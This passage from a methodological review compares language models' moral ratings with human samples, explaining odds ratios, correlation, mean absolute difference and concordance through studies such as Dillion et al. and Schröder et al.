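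When the models had to choose, they took the same side of the tragic trade-offs in 52 of 60 sessions, while people split about evenly. Hubbard and colleagues consider this a sign of insincerity, because the models had rated these decisions as difficult. But an answer can be the same in every session and still be hesitant, as it might be for a person who found the choice hard. The models answered on a sliding scale, where lower numbers meant a stronger preference for the first option. They averaged 2.65 on tragic trade-offs and 1.48 on taboo ones, so their preference was weaker when both values were sacred.

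### Predicting people's answers

The experiments so far mostly asked models for their own judgments. Researchers can instead ask a model how other people would answer. A model that predicted people perfectly would reproduce the human answers about the chairman even if its own judgment was the same in both versions.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 US survey experiments on nationally representative samples. GPT-4 simulated the answers of a representative group of Americans in each condition, and the difference between the average answers was the predicted treatment effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results. A later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, used a slightly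 different set of 469 effects from 119,330 people. The correlation was again strong, including for studies not yet published or posted when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not simply recalling results.

GPT-4 ranked the treatments well but overestimated how much they would change people's answers. Steve Bickley, an economist at the Queensland University of Technology, puts the predicted effects at about twice the real size. The human answers came from nationally representative samples, so the use of crowdworkers can't explain this error.

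*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested models' predictions of real-world behaviour in 276 field experiments. *The AI interviewer* gives the predictions' accuracy as about 78 percent. Accurate prediction doesn't show that a model has human moral responses of its own. A moral psychologist can predict that people will judge pushing someone differently from pulling a switch in trolley problems, while believing that the two should be judged the same.

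### Gaps that a different human sample could explain

One way to judge a gap between a model and people is by how much the human sample would have to change to remove it. If people who hold a view are a quarter as likely as others to join a sample, the odds of finding that view in the sample are a quarter of the odds in the population. The ratio of the odds in two groups therefore shows how strongly recruitment would have to favour one side to produce the gap. The table compares gaps between human samples from earlier sections with gaps between people and models.

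| Answer | Higher share | Lower share | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would turn the trolley | Prime Panels, 89.3% | Mechanical Turk, 78.2% | 2.3 |
| Supports a ban on same-sex marriage | Internet panel, 30.7% | Mechanical Turk, 15.6% | 2.4 |
| Approves of pushing the man | Moral Machine visitors, 51% | Original participants, 11% | 8.4 |
| Approves of diverting the trolley | *Many Labs 2*, 71% | GPT-3.5, 36% | 4.4 |
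| Takes the models' usual side in a tragic trade-off | Four models, 87% | People, about 50% | 6.5 |
| Approves of pushing the man | *Many Labs 2*, 17% | GPT-3.5, under 1% | over 20 |

GPT-3.5 always rejected pushing the man, and a change of sample could not explain so large a difference from the human answers. People aged 60 or over, the most underrepresented group in the earlier comparisons, were about one-eleventh as likely as younger adults to be in a Mechanical Turk sample. Even if only they had approved of pushing, underrepresenting them this much would not have lowered approval from 17 percent to below 1 percent.

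The gaps on diverting the trolley and on tragic trade-offs are larger than the two gaps between US samples, but smaller than the gap between the original trolley participants and the Moral Machine's visitors, who differed in nationality and age and answered a differently worded question. Replacing crowdworkers with a sample of the US public would probably not close the first two gaps, but using a sample from another country might.

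The unanimous answers about the chairman are harder to explain because each model gave only about 100 of them. A model that gave the other answer 3 percent of the time would still produce 100 identical answers about one time in 20. About a fifth of people disagreed with the majority in each version, so a model's odds of giving the majority answer could be as little as 8 times those of people. Crowdworkers on a platform are unlikely to differ that much from the public, but a low sampling temperature could easily have removed a few dissenting answers.

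Llama 2 rated the validity of consent at 2.22 on average, compared with 5.70 for people, a gap of about three human standard deviations. No difference between human samples in the earlier sections is nearly that large. In the driving experiment, GPT-4's contrast was twice as large in points as the human one. This is less remarkable, because human samples have differed by more than that. The framing effect was three times as large on Prolific as on Mechanical Turk. The human preference in the consent experiment was so slight that it might reverse in another sample of people.

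Politics can explain some gaps between the moral values of models and people, but not others. Almeida and colleagues found that all four models considered loyalty less relevant to morality than the *Many Labs 2* participants did, and three of them also gave less weight to purity. Park and colleagues cite average ratings from more than 32,000 people, in which liberals scored 0.97 lower than conservatives on loyalty and 1.44 lower on purity. A more liberal human sample would therefore give ratings closer to those of the models. GPT-3.5 rated authority at about 3.35, while the averages for liberals, moderates, conservatives and libertarians ranged from 1.71 to 2.81. No mix of those groups can average more than 2.81, so changing the sample's political balance could not produce GPT-3.5's rating.

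## Correlation and absolute agreement between model and human moral ratings

Researchers who compare a model's moral ratings with people's across many scenarios usually report a correlation. A high correlation shows that the model tends to rate an act higher when people do, but the two sets of ratings can still be far apart. Some researchers therefore also measure the distance between the ratings, which is more sensitive than the correlation to who did the rating.

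### A correlation of 0.95, and gaps on 52 of 60 scenarios

The best-known correlation, 0.95, comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). The researchers compared people's average moral ratings of 464 scenarios with those of text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. The scenarios came from five published papers. Some described bad behaviour, such as shouting at a waiter or taking another driver's parking space, and others described good behaviour, such as rescuing a person from an oncoming car. Ratings ran from −4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). Before the test, the researchers gave the model 16 other scenarios as examples.

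In one of the five datasets, the researchers also calculated the correlation separately for men, women and different age groups. It was above 0.93 in every group, so a sample with a different mix of ages or sexes would have given much the same result.

Dillion and colleagues called their finding "just one anecdote" and described cases where the model and people disagreed. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not. The model judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

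Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023) reported that the model's responses "correlated 95%" with human ones. A correlation of 0.95 means that a straight line relating the two sets of ratings accounts for about 90 percent of the variation between scenarios (0.95² ≈ 0.90). It does not mean that 95 percent of the answers matched, as readers could easily assume, because the ratings can lie close to a line without being equal.

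In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared ratings by text-davinci-003 and the newer GPT-4o with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, describe the correlation as almost perfect. But ChatGPT's ratings clearly differed from people's in 52 of the 60 situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). ChatGPT tended to rate good and neutral actions as better than people did, and bad actions as worse.

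One model used nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while the human ratings took 57 different values. Averaging probably explains part of this difference, because an average of many answers can fall between points on the scale, while a single answer is usually a round number. But the models also gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently.

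### Three measures of agreement

Let *H* be the average human rating of each scenario and *M* the model's rating. The Pearson correlation, the usual kind, is

*r* = Cov(*H*, *M*) / √(Var(*H*) × Var(*M*)).

It measures how closely the points follow a straight line, so neither a constant shift nor a stretched scale changes it.

The mean absolute difference is the average size of the gap, ignoring its direction:

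mean absolute difference = average of |*M* − *H*|.

The concordance coefficient combines the two ideas:

concordance = 2 Cov(*H*, *M*) / [Var(*H*) + Var(*M*) + (mean of *H* − mean of *M*)²].

The coefficient of absolute agreement equals 1 only if every model rating equals the corresponding human rating. It is lower if the two sets of ratings are not perfectly correlated, if the model's ratings are more or less spread out than people's, or if the model's average rating is too high or too low.

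Suppose the public's average ratings of five acts are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model's are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. The variances are 2 and 8 and the covariance is 4, so the correlation is 4/√16 = 1. The absolute gaps between the ratings are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which average 1.2. Both means are 0, so the concordance is (2 × 4)/(2 + 8) = 0.80. Like Grizzard and colleagues' models, this model exaggerates how good or bad the acts are, which lowers the concordance but not the correlation.

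The table shows what happens if the researcher uses crowdworkers' ratings instead of the public's.

| Human ratings | Correlation | Mean absolute difference | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.00 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| Crowdworkers who rate every act 0.5 higher | 1.00 | 1.3 | 0.78 |
| Crowdworkers who rate only the middle act higher, by 2 | 0.87 | 1.6 | 0.74 |

A constant shift changes the two measures of distance but not the correlation, while an uneven shift changes all three. In the last row, the model seems to rank the acts less accurately than it does, because the crowdworkers disagree with the public about one of them.

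Some researchers also report the signed bias, which is the average of *M* − *H*. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a comparison of language models' scores with human ratings, uses it alongside correlation and the mean absolute difference. In the example with the public's ratings, the signed bias is 0 because the model rates good acts higher than the public does and bad acts lower, and these differences cancel. A bias near zero is therefore poor evidence that individual ratings are accurate.

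### Why a wide range of scenarios raises the correlation

Suppose a model's rating of each act is the human rating plus a random error. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of *s* across acts and the errors have a standard deviation of *e*, the expected correlation is about

*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + *e*²).

When the errors are the same size, the correlation depends on how much the acts differ from one another. In the table, *e* is always 1.

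| Spread of human ratings across acts (*s*) | Correlation | Concordance | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (murders and rescues) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| 1 (acts of a similar kind) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 (nearly equal acts) | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.8 |

The model is equally inaccurate in every row, and the mean absolute difference is the same in each. But a researcher who chose murders and rescues would report a correlation more than twice as high as one who chose acts that are morally almost equal. Concordance also depends on which acts the researcher chooses.

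Published ratings show how strong this effect can be. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with 30 of Dillion and colleagues' scenarios. People's average ratings fell between 2.40 and 3.40 for the 16 good acts and between −3.49 and −1.96 for the 14 bad acts, so none averaged near zero. The ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini correlated with people's at 0.99.

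A program that gave every good act a 4 and every bad act a −4 would also have reached a correlation of 0.99. On these 30 scenarios, such a correlation shows only that a model can tell good acts from bad ones. A stricter test is to correlate the published averages within each group. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.6 among the bad acts and about −0.1 among the good acts. These figures are rough because each is based on few scenarios and the model rated most of the good acts near the top of the scale.

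GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed from people's by 0.9 points on average, nearly always in the more extreme direction, yet its concordance was 0.96. Disagreement among people may explain part of the 0.9-point difference. If most people rate an act 4 and a few rate it 1, the average is around 3, while a model that always gives the most common answer will rate it 4.

Dillion and colleagues' full set of 464 scenarios was more varied, so their correlation of 0.95 probably reflects more than the difference between good and bad acts. But the set included both, which would have raised the correlation.

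### Scenarios reworded to change their meaning

Schröder and colleagues suspected that models had matched people because the scenarios resembled text in the models' training data. They reworded each scenario slightly, but in a way that changed its meaning a lot. In a scenario about cutting off an elder's beard, they changed "to shame him" to "to shave him". In another, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became a campaign to release rightfully convicted ones.

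Four hundred US participants from Prolific were randomly assigned to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios, and 374 remained after exclusions for failing an attention check. Four models rated both versions. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70b that other researchers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. Each model gave every rating ten times, and the results were averaged.

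| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of the campaign for prisoners fell from 2.60 to −1.35 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted, but GPT-4o-mini's only fell from 3.86 to 3.81. People disapproved of setting traps for stray cats but mildly approved of setting them for rats, while GPT-4o-mini disapproved of both.

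The correlation fell partly because the reworded scenarios covered a narrower moral range. Many of the reworded acts were neither clearly good nor clearly bad, so the standard deviation of people's average ratings across scenarios dropped from 2.9 to 1.3. But if GPT-4o-mini's ratings had followed people's as closely as before, this narrower range would have lowered the correlation only from 0.99 to about 0.95, and it actually fell to 0.53. The mean absolute difference between the model's ratings and people's, which does not depend on the range, tripled from 0.9 to 2.8 points.

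The choice of human sample is also unlikely to explain why GPT-4o-mini's ratings changed less than people's. The change in people's ratings is a treatment effect, and the public's change would be as small as GPT-4o-mini's only if Prolific users responded to the rewording about five times as strongly as the public does.

Some of the reworded scenarios are poor tests of moral judgment, though. In one, a man blocks his wife "from leaving earth or interacting with aliens". People's ratings averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of about 2.5, so people did not agree on an answer. Helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection" received an average rating of 1.76, perhaps because many people also missed the change and read it as helping him across. The scenarios about the prisoners and the rats are better evidence against the models because the new meaning is clear and people's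 ratings changed accordingly.

Henning and Camerer (2026), in *Synthetic AI Agents for Experimental Social Science*, called the pessimism of Schröder and colleagues "a myopic mistake", because developers often fix such flaws within months or years. That is a fair objection to a general conclusion based on four models that are now old. But Henning and Camerer did not test the scenarios on newer models. They also said the models were more sensitive than people to small changes in a prompt, when the models were less sensitive.

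A model can respond too little to a word that matters, such as "rightfully", and too much to details that don't. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites evidence that seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt, such as its formatting, can change a model's output dramatically.

### Newer models

Correlations between model and human ratings on simple moral questions are now so high that they barely distinguish one model from another. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), the correlation with people's morality ratings was 0.99 for GPT-5.4, 0.98 for Kimi K2.5, and 0.97 for Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller and older model.

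On yes-or-no labels, newer models also come close to people in absolute terms. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the annotators' majority label on 88 to 89 percent of items, while the annotators agreed with one another 88 percent of the time. This comparison slightly favors the models, because the majority label of three people is less often odd than one person's label and so is easier to match. If all the items were equally hard, another annotator of the same kind would have matched the majority about 93 percent of the time.

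Wu and Dreher found larger gaps when they asked about more than right and wrong. In their scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never happened. The doctor either stays silent or reports the false billing to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and two samples of people rated the doctor's moral character and motives on six-point scales.

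The models' character ratings correlated with those of the first human sample at 0.90 to 0.95. This is weak evidence because each correlation is calculated from only four pairs of averages, one for each thing the doctor might do. With four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so one in 20 will be above 0.9 by chance.

Llama 3.1 8B shows what such a correlation can hide. It reached 0.92, but it rated the doctor's character almost the same for staying silent (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08). Across all ratings, each model typically missed the human averages by 1.1 to 1.4 points. (This is a root-mean-square difference, which gives large gaps extra weight.)

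The models also got some contrasts wrong. When the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent, people's belief that the doctor wanted to help others did not change (−0.01 points), but every model's rating of that motive rose, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Subtracting a constant from the models' ratings could correct their levels but not this error.

The differences between the two human samples provide a baseline for judging the gaps between models and people. One sample had 125 people, mostly women, with an average age of 34, recruited through a university mailing list and a psychology magazine's website. The other had 742 people from an online panel, with an average age of 49, who read a slightly different version of the story. The second group rated the doctor's sense of duty 0.34 points lower, and the groups did not differ reliably in how helpful or hostile they thought the doctor's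 motives were. The gaps between models and people were mostly much larger than the differences between the two human samples.

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. They measured how often each model chose to break the rule and, separately, how much more often it did so when they changed a detail, such as whether the people at risk were strangers or family. They also asked 132 people the same questions for 20 of the dilemmas.

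To compare levels, they sorted the dilemmas into three classes, according to whether fewer than 40 percent, 40 to 60 percent or more than 60 percent of answers favoured breaking the rule, and counted how often a model's answers put a dilemma in the same class as people's answers did. To compare contrasts, they correlated the ranks of the changes in the model's answers with those in people's, so a model scored well if its answers changed most on the dilemmas where people's did.

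| | Same class as people | Rank correlation, stated benefits | Rank correlation, emotional detail | Rank correlation, close relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

Of the three models, the small open model OpenHermes 2.5 was the worst at matching the levels of people's answers but the best at matching two of the three kinds of change. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model can match people's starting answers without matching how they respond to context.

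The individual correlations are very uncertain, however. Each person saw one of four versions of each dilemma, so only about 33 people answered each version. Chance alone would typically move the difference between two versions by about 12 percentage points, as much as the largest of the average human changes (8, 11 and 12 points). Even a model that reproduced the public's responses exactly would therefore have correlated only modestly with this sample. The classes are also uncertain, because in 12 of the 20 dilemmas between 30 and 70 percent of people favoured breaking the rule, and a somewhat different group of people could have put many of these dilemmas in another class.

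### Choosing a measure

Correlation is suitable for testing whether a model puts acts in the same order as people do, and it works even when the two sets of ratings use different scales. In *Machine individuality* (2026), models rated how positive words are from −3 to 3, while the human ratings ran from 0 to 1, so the raw distance between them would have been meaningless. Crowdworkers are good enough for measuring correlation if they differ from the public by about the same amount on every item. A researcher can also report separate correlations for good acts and bad acts, so that the contrast between the two groups doesn't dominate the result.

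The mean absolute difference is the better measure when someone will use the ratings themselves, for example to estimate how wrong the public thinks an act is. Such an estimate requires a population sample, and the difference should be compared with what chance would produce. In Schröder and colleagues' study, about 187 people rated each original scenario, and their individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.6. The averages from two random samples of that size would differ by about 0.13 points on average, so GPT-4o-mini's difference of 0.9 was about seven times what would be expected by chance.

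Concordance is a convenient single number for ranking several models, provided that they rated the same acts on the same scale as people. Concordance also depends on how varied the acts were, so comparing it between studies is risky. For measuring an experiment's effect, the difference between conditions, in points on the scale, is more informative than any of these measures.

If the correlation is high, a researcher can often correct the levels by collecting human ratings for some of the acts and fitting a line that converts the model's ratings into human ones. On the 30 original scenarios, this would have reduced GPT-4o-mini's average error from 0.9 to about 0.3 points. It could not have corrected the ratings of the reworded scenarios, where the model gave nearly the same score to acts that people judged very differently. The converted ratings estimate the views of the people who supplied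 the human ratings, so a line fitted to crowdworkers' answers would reproduce the crowdworkers' levels rather than the public's.
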